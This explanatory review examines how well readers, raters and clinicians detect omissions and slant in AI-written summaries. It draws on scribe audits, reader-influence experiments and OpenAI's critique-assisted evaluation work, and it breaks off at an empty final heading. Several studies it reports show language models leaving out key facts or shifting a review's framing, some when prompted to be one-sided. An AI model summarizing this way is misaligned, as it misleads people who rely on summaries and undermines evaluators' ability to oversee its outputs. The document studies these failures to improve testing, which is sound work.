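# How well people detect omissions and slant in AI-written summaries, and how to test it

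## Omissions, slant, and what counts as detecting them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write summaries of news articles, meetings, legal files and medical consultations. Many people who receive these summaries never open the original. A summary can mislead them even when every sentence in it is true, by leaving out facts that would have changed their minds.

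Few researchers have directly measured how often people notice omissions or slant in AI-written summaries. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where companies sell "ambient scribes", software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note.

### Faithfulness, completeness and slant

The source is the document, transcript or record that a summary condenses. Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports everything in the summary. A commission error is a statement that the source does not support, whether the software invented it or altered something real. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each: a note that records "no chest pain" when nobody had mentioned chest pain, and a note that records symptoms as lasting one week when the patient had said a year.

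Completeness is the degree to which a summary contains the source facts its purpose requires. An omission is a required fact that the summary leaves out. Both definitions depend on a judgment about which facts are required. Anyone can test for commission errors by splitting a summary into claims and looking each one up in the source. Reiter's blog post *Dont ignore omissions!* (February 2026) explains why omissions are harder to test for. A translation should carry everything over, but unimportant detail can make a summary less useful, so someone who knows the subject and the user must first decide which content was essential. Experts often disagree about that. When two clinicians reviewed 250 candidate omissions for *OmitEHR* (2026), at least one of them called 56.4% meaningful, but both did so for only 28.4%.

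Slant is a one-sided impression. Slant by wording comes from loaded or softened language, while slant by selection comes from which true facts the summary keeps and drops. Slant by selection always involves omissions, but a summary can omit a lot without being slanted if the omissions affect all sides evenly.

It makes sense to judge a summary's balance against its source. A report with seven facts against a scheme and one in its favour does not call for a summary that gives each side equal space. *Bias in News Summarization* (Steen and Markert, 2023) takes this approach to gender and supports it with a small simulation. In two collections of news articles, 62% and 74% of the gendered words were male. A program that picked three sentences at random looked biased when compared with an even split between men and women, scoring 0.15 and 0.24, where 0 means no difference, but it scored only 0.02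 and 0.00 when compared with the articles themselves.

### A bus-lane report, summarized twice

In a hypothetical case, a council tries out a bus lane for a year and commissions a report. The councillors who must decide whether to keep the lane will read only a summary.

The report contains eight facts. Four are favourable: bus journeys were 12% faster, ridership rose 6%, cyclist injuries fell from 8 to 5, and pollution fell 4%. The other four are unfavourable: shop takings fell 9%, two shops closed, the scheme went £1.4m over budget, and side-street traffic rose 15%.

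Summary A keeps all eight.

> Bus journeys are an impressive 12% faster and ridership has climbed a healthy 6%. Cyclist injuries have plunged from 8 to 5, and pollution is down a welcome 4%. Shop takings dipped by just 9% and only two shops closed. The scheme ran a modest £1.4m over budget, while side-street traffic edged up 15%.

Summary B keeps four.

> Bus journeys were 12% faster during the trial, and ridership rose 6%. Cyclist injuries fell from 8 to 5. Pollution fell 4%.

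In a sentence-by-sentence fact check, B scores 100% for faithfulness because the report supports all four of its claims. It covers four of the eight facts the councillors needed, so its completeness score is 50%. A checker who looks only at the faithfulness score will pass B.

Summary A scores 100% on both counts if the checker ignores its slanted wording. A stricter checker might object that 15% more traffic is not "edging up", but could not settle the question from the report. Still, a councillor who distrusts A's tone can cross out "just", "only" and "modest" and recover the figures. Summary B omits the shops, the overspend and the side streets, and nothing in its neutral wording or correct figures would help the councillor notice or recover them.

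Even the completeness score doesn't measure part of the problem with B. A summary that reported the faster buses, the higher ridership, the fall in shop takings and the overspend would also score 100% for faithfulness and 50% for completeness, but it would give the councillors a fair, if incomplete, picture. To distinguish it from B, someone has to sort the missing facts by the side they favour.

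### How common omissions are

Omissions are usually the most common errors that auditors find in AI-drafted clinical notes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), who work at a company that builds evaluation tools, cite three audits in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* in which omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of all errors. The 54% comes from one of two commercial scribes that Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) tested on 11 scripted visits in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*. Omissions were 33 of that scribe's 61 errors and 55 of the other's 66 (83%). *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) found 76.3% across five platforms. The 86.3% comes from *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024), which tested an older-generation general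 chatbot with a one-line prompt. In a fourth audit, Draper and colleagues tested seven scribes on eight acted consultations and classed 83.8% of the errors as omissions.

These audits corroborate one another less than their number suggests. Anderson's and Kernberg's teams share two members and used the same 14 simulated encounters, and Biro worked on Anderson's audit. The grading method also affects the number of omissions found. Anderson and Kernberg graded each note against a checklist of expected facts, so every item on the list was a chance to find an omission.

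A different method gives a much lower share of omissions. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) collected candidate errors from 565 notes by three commercial scribes and had two language models try to refute each one, with a third to break ties. Omissions made up 23.1% of the 618 errors that survived. This procedure favours errors that a reviewer can settle by looking at the text. The panel upheld 32.2% of the candidate errors in doses and measured values but only 6.1% of the candidate omissions. When the team re-judged a sample of 1,295 candidates under four review standards, the omission share ranged from 22.3% to 33.9%. No standard brought it near 54%, so strictness of review cannot explain the whole gap. Differences between products, or in what the reviewers looked for, must account for some of it.

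The figures are closer together when they count affected notes instead of errors. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 physicians judged drafts from their own clinics. They reported an omission in 64 of 356 notes (18%) and a hallucination (invented content) in 41 (11.5%). In the census by Fox and colleagues, 15.4% of notes had an omission.

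The pattern has exceptions. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a test on simulated medication histories, a scribe that also received video made 36 commission errors and 10 omissions. A medication history resembles a form, with a slot for each drug's name, strength and dose, which may make omissions less likely.

Omissions also tend to be milder than hallucinations. Doctors working with Draper and colleagues rated 5.3% of omissions as highly relevant to care or worse, compared with 18.8% of hallucinations. But omissions were so numerous that they still made up 60% of all errors that severe.

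Outside medicine, comparable counts are scarce, and omissions get little attention. Reiter ran a quick search of the papers from the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language technology, and got 96 hits for "hallucination" and none for "omission". For EMNLP, another large conference in the field, the counts were 64 and 1. In his copy of the association's archive from early 2024, the ratio was about five to one. A keyword search misses papers that use terms such as "coverage" or "missing content", so the zero exaggerates the neglect of omissions, but they probably do get less attention than hallucinations.

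### Readers, raters and auditors

How well people can detect omissions and slant depends on whether they can see the source. Readers, such as the councillors, see only the summary. They can react to loaded words, and they can notice a gap if they already know what this kind of report should cover. For example, a councillor who has sat through other road schemes may ask what this one cost, even though nothing in B would prompt the question.

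A rater judges one summary at a time with the full source report open, and so can find all four of B's omissions, given time and a reason to look. Many testers also give the rater an answer key listing the source facts that the summary had to contain. The rater then only has to check whether each fact is there, rather than search the source for what was left out.

Doctors who check notes of their own visits fall between these two positions, because they have no transcript but were in the room. Biro and colleagues argue that having been there helps doctors more with wrong statements, which they only need to recognize as wrong, than with omissions, where they have to recall the missing detail without a cue, perhaps after seeing several more patients. In the clinics Taylor and colleagues studied, physicians reviewed their notes a median of 3.9 hours after the visit. Their 18% therefore includes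 only the omissions they remembered, and the true figure could well be higher.

An auditor looks for patterns across many summaries, which is the only way to detect some kinds of slant. Suppose a model summarizes the bus-lane report with three favourable facts and one unfavourable one. Of the 70 ways to choose four facts from the report's eight, 16 give that split, so random choice would produce it 23% of the time. A rater who sees only that summary has little reason to call it slanted. But if the model does the same with nine more reports that have the same mix of facts, random choice would produce ten such splits in a row less than once in a million tries. Real summarizers do not choose at random, since some facts matter more than others, and a fair test has to allow for that.

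Steen and Markert define inclusion bias similarly. A summarizer is unbiased if the chance that a person mentioned in a news article appears in the summary does not depend on that person's demographic group. Since this is a claim about probabilities, nobody can confirm or refute it from a single summary that leaves out a woman the article mentions.

### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

The detection rate is the share of flawed summaries that a judge flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound summaries that the same judge flags. The judge may be a reader, a rater or a model judge, which is a language model prompted to evaluate summaries. To compute either rate, the tester must know which summaries are flawed. Testers usually do this by using planted errors, which are omissions, alterations or slant introduced on purpose.

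Neither the detection rate nor the false-alarm rate measures skill on its own, so we need the difference between them. A councillor who objects to every summary scores 100% on both, and one who decides by tossing a coin averages 50% on both.

Fox and colleagues report a case in which the detection rate alone would have misled them. They gave a model judge 300 medical texts, 156 with one wrong statement each and 144 without, and compared two prompts that were identical except for an added request in one to check for completeness. The addition raised detection from 87.8% to 96.8% (14 more flawed texts caught) and false alarms from 52.8% to 72.9% (29 more sound texts flagged). None of the planted mistakes was an omission, so the judge had no planted omissions to find, and the request just made it flag more texts of both kinds. When the team held false alarms at 10% for both prompts, the detection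 rates were the same to three decimal places.

Human judges raise the same difficulty. To check the panel of models in their census, Fox and colleagues showed a physician on their team 21 errors that the panel had upheld, mixed with 9 that it had rejected. The physician accepted 20 of the upheld errors and all 9 of the rejected ones. An outside clinician accepted all 12 upheld errors and all 4 rejected ones in another set. The rejected items may well have been real errors, since the panel was strict, but the test included no items known to be sound. The team concedes that it cannot tell whether the flags were accurate or the clinicians were agreeing with whatever a researcher showed them.

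How often a flag is correct also depends on a third quantity, how common flaws are. Suppose 18% of notes contain an omission, as in Taylor's clinics, and a rater detects 60% of the flawed notes with a false-alarm rate of 20%. Out of 1,000 notes, the rater flags 108 of the 180 flawed ones and 164 of the 820 sound ones. About three in five flags are wrong, even though the rater performs clearly better than chance.

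Studies should also state whether their detection rate counts summaries or single flaws, since researchers use both. If a rater reads the bus-lane report, notices that B never mentions the overspend and looks no further, the rater has detected one flawed summary out of one, but only one of its four omissions.

### Noticing, rating and being influenced

Studies of flawed summaries measure at least three outcomes: whether people notice the flaw (that is, can point to it), whether they rate the summary lower, and whether the summary changes what they believe or decide. People often cite a result for one outcome as if it applied to another.

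Ratings can diverge sharply from error counts. Anderson and colleagues counted the key facts that each platform's notes left out or got wrong, and scored the notes on a standard scale of documentation quality from 9 to 45.

| Platform | Key facts missing or wrong | Key facts missing | Mean quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7% | 13.3% | 35.0 |
| B | 23.2% | 17.9% | 38.4 |
| C | 22.1% | 17.3% | 39.4 |
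| D | 23.3% | 18.7% | 35.5 |
| E | 46.1% | 34.1% | 32.3 |

Platform A made the fewest errors but ranked fourth of five on quality, while Platform E mishandled nearly half of the key facts and lost only a few points for it. Across all five platforms, the notes missed or garbled 26.3% of the key facts and still averaged 36 on the quality scale, close to the 36.6 that, according to Kernberg and colleagues, was rated "good or excellent" in earlier work. The scale combines nine qualities, including thoroughness, organization and succinctness, and leaving things out can improve a note's score for succinctness. A high rating is therefore poor evidence that the raters found nothing missing, and a low rating may reflect clumsy prose.

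Edits are an equally ambiguous sign. In Taylor and colleagues' pilot, physicians left 143 of 960 drafts unchanged. Those drafts may have been fine, or the physicians may not have read them closely.

Influence is even harder to observe, because people are poorly placed to report what influenced them. A councillor may notice the adjectives in summary A and mark it down for tone, yet still come away feeling that the shops did all right. Another may give summary B top marks for clarity and neutrality, then vote to keep the lane. If asked whether the summary swayed their vote, either could only guess. To measure the influence, a tester has to give B to some councillors at random and a complete, neutral summary to the rest, then compare the votes. The difference between the groups is the influence of the missing facts, whether or not B's readers suspected an omission.

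## What readers notice when they see only the summary

Anyone who plans to test summaries must first decide whether the judges will see the source. Readers, who see only the summary, are useful judges because the summary is meant for them, they are easy to recruit, and each one needs only a few minutes. But they can react only to what the summary contains. They can notice the loaded words in summary A of the bus-lane report, but they need a clue from elsewhere to suspect that summary B leaves facts out.

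### Where a clue could come from

An odd gap in the text can reveal an omission, as can prior knowledge such as a councillor's experience of other road schemes. In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite news articles for an experiment at the University of Delaware. One article covered an attack and a travel ban. The attacker was Egyptian, and Egypt was not among the banned countries, but one rewrite left out his nationality. An alert reader might find it strange that a story about banning people by nationality never gives the attacker's. Three reviewers trained in political science raised problems of this kind, and one remarked that "the onus is on the reader to catch the illogical justification", but they had the original article to compare. The team used a different article for the experiment.

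A warning can also make readers suspicious. But after reading "this summary may leave out unfavourable findings", the councillor still wouldn't know which findings are missing, and the warning would sound just as plausible above a complete summary. Unless readers have some way to check, a warning is likely to increase false alarms as well as detections.

### Omission neglect

Psychologists use the term "omission neglect" for the tendency to judge on the information given without noticing what is missing. In an early demonstration, published in 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and asked what share of failures each reason accounted for. The full diagram had six named causes, including the battery and the ignition, and a seventh branch for all other problems. People who saw it assigned 8% of failures to "other".

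A second group saw the diagram without the starting system, the ignition and mischief. The first group had assigned 39% of failures to those three causes, so the second group should have put about 47% under "other", but they put 14% there. A third group, whose diagram lacked the battery, the fuel system and the engine, put 23% under "other" when they should have put 61%.

Most people know that a flat battery can stop a car from starting. The third group's estimates suggest that knowing a fact is not enough to notice its absence, and that something also has to remind people of it. The diagram even had a branch that invited people to think about what was missing, and summaries normally have no such prompt. But dividing up percentages is an unfamiliar task, and people may be better at noticing a gap in a report on a subject they follow.

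A missing qualifier in prose can have a similar effect. Marta Serra-Garcia, an economist at UC San Diego, studied nearly 600 summaries of scientific research, all written by people, and more than 3,700 readers. Dropping a qualifier such as "in mice" changed what readers learned. Because people wrote the summaries, the study also shows that the problem is older than AI summaries. The result doesn't show how many readers suspected that a qualifier was missing.

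### How far a one-sided summary moves people

Two experiments with AI summaries measured how the summaries influenced readers, but not whether readers detected omissions or slant. For the larger one, *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), Xu, Dash and colleagues registered their main hypotheses in advance and recruited 2,004 US adults. Each participant saw a mock page of twelve search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Four results described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. Four in five participants also saw a 100-word AI summary, which the team had told OpenAI's GPT-4o to write emphasizing only the benefits or only the harms.

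The summaries moved people's attitudes in the expected direction. On a six-point scale, participants who saw a benefit summary were 0.38 points more favourable than those who saw the same results with no summary, and participants who saw a harm summary were 0.40 points less favourable. The two groups were 0.77 points apart. Harm summaries also shifted what people planned to do and which policies they supported, each by about a third of a point, while benefit summaries had no statistically clear effect on either.

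The search results around each summary contained the facts it left out. Strictly speaking, then, participants saw more than the summary and could have used the results to correct it. But they couldn't click on the results, and half of them finished the whole study in about four and a half minutes. Many may have read the summary instead of the rest of the page, as people often do with real search engines.

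Xu and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted the summary and how useful they found it, but not whether it seemed biased or incomplete. Participants rated harm summaries as more useful than benefit summaries, and trust did not differ reliably between the two. These ratings can't establish whether readers noticed the slant, because every summary was one-sided. If readers had noticed and marked all the summaries down equally, the comparison would have come out the same. A balanced summary would have provided a baseline.

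The experiment gives some support to the idea that prior knowledge protects people. The effect of benefit summaries on participants' attitudes shrank by 0.19 points for each step up a six-point scale of self-reported familiarity with the topic. Harm summaries showed no such pattern. Participants rated their familiarity after seeing the page, which may have affected their ratings.

The other experiment found a much bigger effect, and its headline figure has been widely repeated. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) reports that people were "32% more likely" to buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. The experiment had 70 participants and used products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Participants said they would buy in 83.7% of cases after a summary and 52.3% after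 an original review, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. The "32%" is the difference in percentage points between the rounded figures, 84% and 52%. In relative terms, participants were 60% more likely to say they would buy after reading a summary.

UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* used summaries chosen for their extreme changes in framing, all of which turned a neutral or negative review positive. In an earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, each of the four models tested made such a change in about 4% of its summaries of electronics reviews, and more often turned a positive review neutral. Other products may differ. Quan and Shen (2026), in *Soft Deception by Design*, found AI summaries of hotel reviews more positive than the reviews. The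 31-point gap is best read as the effect a badly skewed summary can have, rather than the effect of a typical one.

Even for skewed summaries, the evidence is less firm than it looks. In their replies to peer reviewers, Alessa and colleagues give a chi-squared statistic of 78 for the purchase decisions. If each of the 70 participants had given one answer, the statistic could not have exceeded 70. If the two groups of answers were about the same size, it implies roughly 700 decisions, or ten per person. A test that treats all of these as independent overstates the certainty, because ten answers from one person carry less information than one answer from each of ten people. The team also asked what people would pay and analysed the answers with a model suited to repeated judgments. In that analysis, skewed summaries raised the price people would pay by 4.5%, a statistically clear but much smaller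 difference.

The team added the human experiment in response to a peer reviewer, who considered the lack of human participants the paper's biggest problem. The area chair, who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision, later called the added experiment a pilot study. The reviewer also objected that the paper had no comparison with human summarizers, and it still has none. An equally glowing summary written by a person might have sold just as many headsets, and the team concedes it has not established whether models are more biased than people.

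The reviewer also argued that a change of tone can be reasonable editing. An example in the earlier version of the paper shows why this is hard to settle. A customer begins a review by calling a tablet "fun" and "useful", complains about its storage, and ends by saying they returned it. GPT-3.5's summary mentioned what the customer had enjoyed, listed most of the complaints and reported the return. Alessa and colleagues counted this as a shift from neutral to negative, but a shopper might say that the summary conveyed the main point. Someone who saw only the summary could not know that the customer had also found the tablet light, attractive and at times very fast.

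### Asking readers directly

The Delaware experiment did ask people for their opinion of the text. Khatiwada and colleagues had ChatGPT and Grok rewrite a news article about changes at FEMA, the US disaster-relief agency, in four ways, with either neutral or emotional language and either one perspective or two. For the one-sided versions, the prompt told the model to leave out opposing views. Each version went to 45 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and another 45 read the original. Participants, who did not yet know that a model had rewritten anything, rated the article from 1 to 7 for bias, trustworthiness and how far its arguments favoured one side.

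| Version | Bias | Trustworthiness | One-sidedness of arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original article | 5.00 | 5.38 | 5.33 |
| Neutral, two perspectives | 4.80 | 5.27 | 5.27 |
| Neutral, one perspective | 5.02 | 5.20 | 5.42 |
| Emotional, two perspectives | 5.36 | 5.44 | 5.53 |
| Emotional, one perspective | 5.16 | 5.42 | 5.38 |

Leaving out the opposing views made almost no difference to readers' ratings of one-sidedness and bias. The two versions with one perspective averaged 5.40 for one-sidedness, the same as the two versions with both perspectives. For bias, the one-perspective versions averaged 5.09 and the others 5.08. In the neutral pair, the one-sided article scored slightly higher on both measures, as it should have, but in the emotional pair it scored slightly lower.

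Emotional language had more effect, with an average bias rating of 5.26 against 4.91 for neutral language. This fits the idea that readers can react to a text's wording but not to facts it leaves out. The evidence is weak, however, because the four versions differed only marginally in perceived bias (p = .046), and no pair differed reliably after correction for multiple comparisons.

The language seems to have affected readers' feelings more than their bias ratings. The rewritten versions, especially the emotional ones, raised disgust by up to 0.74 points, anxiety by up to 0.69 and anger by up to 0.58 on a five-point scale, compared with the original article. Readers who had become noticeably angrier gave almost the same bias rating, which is another reason not to use ratings to measure influence.

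The experiment doesn't prove that readers can't notice omissions, because it used a single article and a full-length rewrite rather than a summary. It was also too small to rule out a modest effect. The team's figures suggest that individual ratings varied by about 1.2 points around the average. With 90 people in each group, leaving out the opposing views could have raised or lowered ratings by up to about 0.4 points without being detected.

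The omissions may also have been mild. Khatiwada and colleagues used software to label each sentence as for, against or neutral, then calculated how mixed the labels were, on a scale from 0 (all sentences take the same stance) to 1.58 (an even three-way split). The versions with two perspectives scored 1.40 and 1.37, and the one-sided versions scored 1.30 and 1.22. By this measure, the one-sided articles were still fairly mixed, although human reviewers agreed that the rewriting had done what the prompt asked.

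Oddly, readers of the original article rated it well above the midpoint for both bias and trustworthiness. Some may have thought an article can be both, but others may have clicked on the upper half of every scale, which would make it hard to turn the ratings into a detection rate. If a tester counted any one-sidedness score of 5 or more as a detection, a large share of the original article's readers would probably count as false alarms, because their average score was 5.33.

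After the first ratings, the team told participants that a language model had altered the article, showed them the original and asked them to rate again. Bias and one-sidedness ratings did not change reliably. Trust fell by about a quarter of a point, although the paper's abstract reports that disclosure improved it. The team did not ask whether the model had omitted anything until participants had seen the original, so the answers cannot show what a reader would notice without it.

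None of these experiments tested whether people without the source could find an omission planted in an AI summary. Such a test may not exist yet. Until someone runs one, no one has a sound basis for quoting the percentage of omissions that ordinary readers catch. Omission neglect and the Delaware ratings suggest only that it would be low.

### Readers' politics

When a reader calls a text biased, the complaint may reflect the reader's own position. For example, people with strong views tend to see balanced coverage as biased against their side, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. In the classic experiment, published in 1985 by Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, pro-Israeli and pro-Arab viewers watched the same television news coverage of a massacre in Beirut, and each group judged it biased against its own side.

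Khatiwada and colleagues use the effect to explain why the emotional version with two perspectives got the highest bias rating in their table. They say emotional language made each side's arguments more provocative, so everyone found something to object to. That is possible, but the experiment can't confirm it. The difference was not statistically reliable, and participants rated how biased the article seemed but not whom it was biased against. Comparing parties within each version would also have been difficult. The sample was about 52% Democrats and 40% Republicans, so a group of 45 would contain roughly 23 Democrats and 18 Republicans.

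Xu and colleagues matched their sample to the US population on political affiliation. They looked at whether familiarity with the topic and trust in AI changed a summary's effect, but their planned comparisons did not include party. It is therefore still unclear how much politics affects people's judgments of AI summaries in particular.

Averaging across political groups can make a slanted summary look less biased than a fair one. Suppose 100 supporters and 100 opponents of the bus lane read a fair summary, and 40 people in each group call it biased against their side. Another 100 supporters and 100 opponents read summary B, which has only the good news, and 55 opponents and 10 supporters complain. Overall, 40% of readers object to the fair summary and only 33% object to the slanted one.

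Splitting the results by group corrects that mistake. Opponents object to B 15 percentage points more often than to the fair summary. Those 15 points are the best evidence of detection in the example, because 40 out of 100 opponents would have complained about the fair summary too. Supporters object less often to B, presumably because it pleases them. If most of the people in a test agree with a summary's slant, the test may well miss it.

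### If the judges have to be readers

Sometimes a tester has to show readers only the summary, for instance because the source is confidential or because the client wants to know how the public will react. These readers are well suited to showing how a summary influences beliefs and decisions, provided that some of them receive a fair summary for comparison. They can also point out wording that grates, but they cannot know whether the summary is complete without seeing the source.

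To find out whether readers suspect an omission, a tester should ask an open question before using words such as "missing" or "biased", which would warn them. For the bus lane, the question could be "What else would you want to know before you vote?" A councillor who writes "what did it cost?" has noticed that the cost is missing, even without knowing about the overspend. The tester can then count how many readers of B ask about costs, shops or side streets.

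That count needs to be compared with answers to the same question from readers of a complete summary, because some people ask about costs whatever they read. If 30% of those readers ask about money even though their summary covers it, and 40% of B's readers do, only the extra 10 points can count as a response to the omission. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, a test needs about 360 readers per group, eight times as many as read each version in the Delaware experiment.

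Ratings can follow the open question, and any question about bias should ask which side the summary favours. Before readers see the summary, the tester should record their views on the issue, so that the summary cannot affect their answers. It also helps to ask them then what they know about the subject. If only the councillors who have sat through other road schemes ask about the cost, the result reflects what experienced readers notice, and a summary meant for the general public will have far fewer such readers.

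## How many errors raters catch when they can check the source

A rater who has the bus-lane report open next to summary B could find all four missing facts. It is less clear how often raters do this, because only a few studies have compared what raters found with a list of known flaws. In the study closest to the councillors' situation, paid raters found a deliberately hidden flaw 27% of the time. In another, clinicians checking medical summaries found about half of the omissions. There are good reasons to expect omissions to be harder to find than false statements, but there is too little evidence from human raters to confirm this or rule it out.

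### Why omissions should be harder to find

If summary B said that bus journeys were 21% faster, a rater could search the report for "journeys" and find the correct figure of 12%. An omission gives the rater nothing to search for. Fox and colleagues make a similar point about model judges, which they say struggle because an omission "leaves no text to point at". The rater has to read the report, decide which facts the summary needed, remember them and look for each one in the summary, and can make a mistake at any step. The rater also has more to check, because summary B makes four claims, while a 100-page report may contain several hundred facts that someone could think essential.

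The last step takes more care than it seems to, because a fact may appear somewhere unexpected. In the consultation notes that Fox and colleagues studied, 32% of the recorded facts appeared in more than one place. The team tried 126 times to delete a fact completely from a note, and 44% of the attempts failed its checks, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. In a separate exercise, a physician on the team was asked to judge ten possible omissions, eight of them from excerpts of the notes. The physician declined to judge two, saying of one that they "would need to see more of the note to judge really".

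Raters seem to spot an omission much more easily when they are told which fact to look for. The same physician was asked about the missing fact in six notes from which the team had removed one, and correctly confirmed all six omissions. Six cases judged by a member of the team are weak evidence, but the contrast with the rates below suggests that raters have more trouble thinking of the fact than checking for it.

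The argument is weaker for invented claims. If a note records "no chest pain" and nobody mentioned chest pain, the rater has to read the whole transcript to be sure. The rater knows what to look for, but may have to read as much as someone checking for omissions. Altered claims are easier to check because the source contains the correct version.

Some omissions may be easier to catch than some alterations. A councillor who has just read that two shops closed would probably notice that summary B never mentions shops, but might not notice if a summary gave the rise in side-street traffic as 13% instead of 15%. The difficulty depends on the fact as well as the type of flaw, so a fair comparison requires deleting and altering the same facts.

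### Paid raters and summaries written to mislead

The most informative experiment is from OpenAI. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a language model could help people find flaws in summaries, as part of a search for ways to supervise models on tasks that people find hard to judge. The model is now old, but some raters worked without it on summaries written by people, and there is no obvious reason why their results should be out of date.

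The raters were contractors fluent in English, and OpenAI paid them by the hour. They judged topic-based summaries, which cover one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. The texts were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web articles, mostly news. For this experiment, the team chose longer passages of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. The summaries were no longer than a paragraph.

Each topic had three summaries. The model wrote one, and a contractor wrote two, one honest and one meant to mislead. For the misleading summary, the team asked for severe flaws that readers would take a long time to spot. A flaw could be an inaccuracy, such as contradicting something the passage only implied, or the omission of an important but easily overlooked detail. The contractor also wrote down the intended flaw, usually one per summary.

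Six other contractors, none of whom had seen the passage before, then looked for flaws. Each judged one of the three summaries, either without help or with up to eight critiques from the model. A critique was a short comment pointing out one flaw, and raters could adopt the model's critiques with a click and edit them. The team set no time limit. It told raters to write as many critiques as they could, to take enough time to cover every possible critique at least 90% of the time, and to read only as much of the passage as they needed. Afterwards, the person who wrote each misleading summary checked whether the raters had found the intended flaw.

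Raters working alone found the flaw 27% of the time, compared with 45% for raters who had the model's critiques. The paper's introduction says they found it "50% more often", which understates the result. The paper's detailed results and OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) both give 27% and 45%, an increase of 18 percentage points, or about two-thirds. On OpenAI's page, "50% more" refers to the number of flaws that raters found in the model's own summaries.

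Both rates have a standard error of five points, so the true rate for raters working alone could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 37%, and the improvement anywhere from 4 to 32 points.

Even so, a 27% detection rate is low for people who had the passage, unlimited time and instructions to be thorough. The writers had tried to hide the flaws, which is not the case with most AI summaries, and the advice to read only what was necessary may have led raters to miss some omissions. The result is best read as a detection rate for serious flaws that are easy to overlook. It probably underestimates how often people would notice that a summary had left out a report's main finding.

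In another example from the paper, a rater would have to read to the end of the story to notice the flaw in its summary. The narrator describes a quiet king who does all the work himself, and finally thanks "Minecraft Steve". The summary described the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned the video game. The flaw is hard to classify, because "medieval kingdom" could count as an inaccuracy as well as an omission.

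The figures of 27% and 45% combine omissions and inaccuracies, so we can't tell from them which were harder to find. The closest thing to a breakdown is the types of critique that raters wrote. With the model's help, raters wrote more critiques of both inaccuracies and missing content, but the increase was larger for missing content. That could be because raters working alone tend to overlook omissions, or because the model mostly suggested omissions and raters accepted its suggestions. Critiques of minor flaws increased the most, and it is easy to find something minor that a one-paragraph summary leaves out. OpenAI released the misleading summaries along with the intended flaws and the raters' critiques, so another team could sort the flaws by type and estimate a separate rate for each.

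The experiment doesn't provide a false-alarm rate either, because it included no summaries that were known to be sound, and even the honest ones had flaws. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged whether each critique was valid. They accepted 73% of the critiques that raters wrote alone and 71% of those written with the model's help. They therefore considered more than a quarter of the critiques invalid, although they may not be fair judges of complaints about their own work. The model's help did not noticeably lower the quality of the critiques, which makes it less likely that raters found more flaws just by accepting everything the model suggested.

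Raters working alone criticized 54% of the model's own summaries and gave them an average score of 5.6 out of 7. With help, they criticized 78% and gave an average score of 4.9. There was no answer key, so some of the extra criticism could have been unjustified, and the 24-point increase isn't a reliable measure of how many flawed summaries raters missed when working alone.

A second person might have helped about as much as the model did. If two raters each find 27% of flaws independently, together they will find about 47%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a flaw that one person overlooks is often hard for others to see too.

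### Clinicians checking medical summaries

A more recent study, *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), looked at omissions alone and found a higher detection rate. The team built software that highlights source sentences a medical summary may have wrongly left out, and tried it in a preliminary study of 75 reviews by clinicians. Without the software, clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions. With it, they found 60.3% themselves and took no longer. The headline figure of 79.0% for assisted reviews appears to include omissions that the software highlighted but the clinicians did not find themselves.

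The 50.4% counts individual omissions, so the clinicians may have recognized a much larger share of the summaries as incomplete. Some of the apparent misses may also be disagreements about what the summary needed. To check the software's labels, Bedi and colleagues had two clinicians label omissions in 46 documents. The two clinicians' agreement, measured by F1 score (0 for no overlap, 1 for identical lists), was 0.85 on summaries of hospital stays and 0.72 on consultation notes. If their lists were about equally long, one clinician would be credited with detecting only 72% to 85% of the omissions the other labeled, even if neither had overlooked anything they considered important.

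The two clinicians in *OmitEHR* disagreed more, although they were judging omissions that software had already pointed out. Their verdicts imply that each accepted, on average, only about two-thirds of the omissions the other had confirmed. A clinician scored against a colleague's list could therefore get only 67%, even when shown every candidate omission. Yet 24 of the 25 summaries had at least one omission that both clinicians accepted, so they would have agreed more easily that a summary was incomplete than on everything it was missing.

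Other clinicians have disagreed about errors more generally. Fox and colleagues cite two 2026 studies by Bergman, Liu and colleagues, who work for a scribe company. In one, ten outside clinicians judged whether an automated reviewer's flags were genuine, and their agreement was 0.24, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. In the other, clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. Either the clinicians missed many errors or the software raised many false alarms, and finding out which would require testing both on notes with known errors.

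A rater can also see a missing fact and dismiss it as unimportant, and the rater's speed can affect that judgment. A physician on Fox and colleagues' team graded 24 facts in just under eight minutes. A model had classed ten of them as both critical and missing from a note. The physician, who could not see the model's grades, rated only one of those ten critical, but raised the total to six after reading the model's reasons. One of the six was a patient's cough, which mattered more because the patient also had calf symptoms, and the combination can point to a blood clot in the lung. The physician may have worked too fast to make that connection, or the model's explanations may have been persuasive.

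### Physicians approving AI-drafted replies

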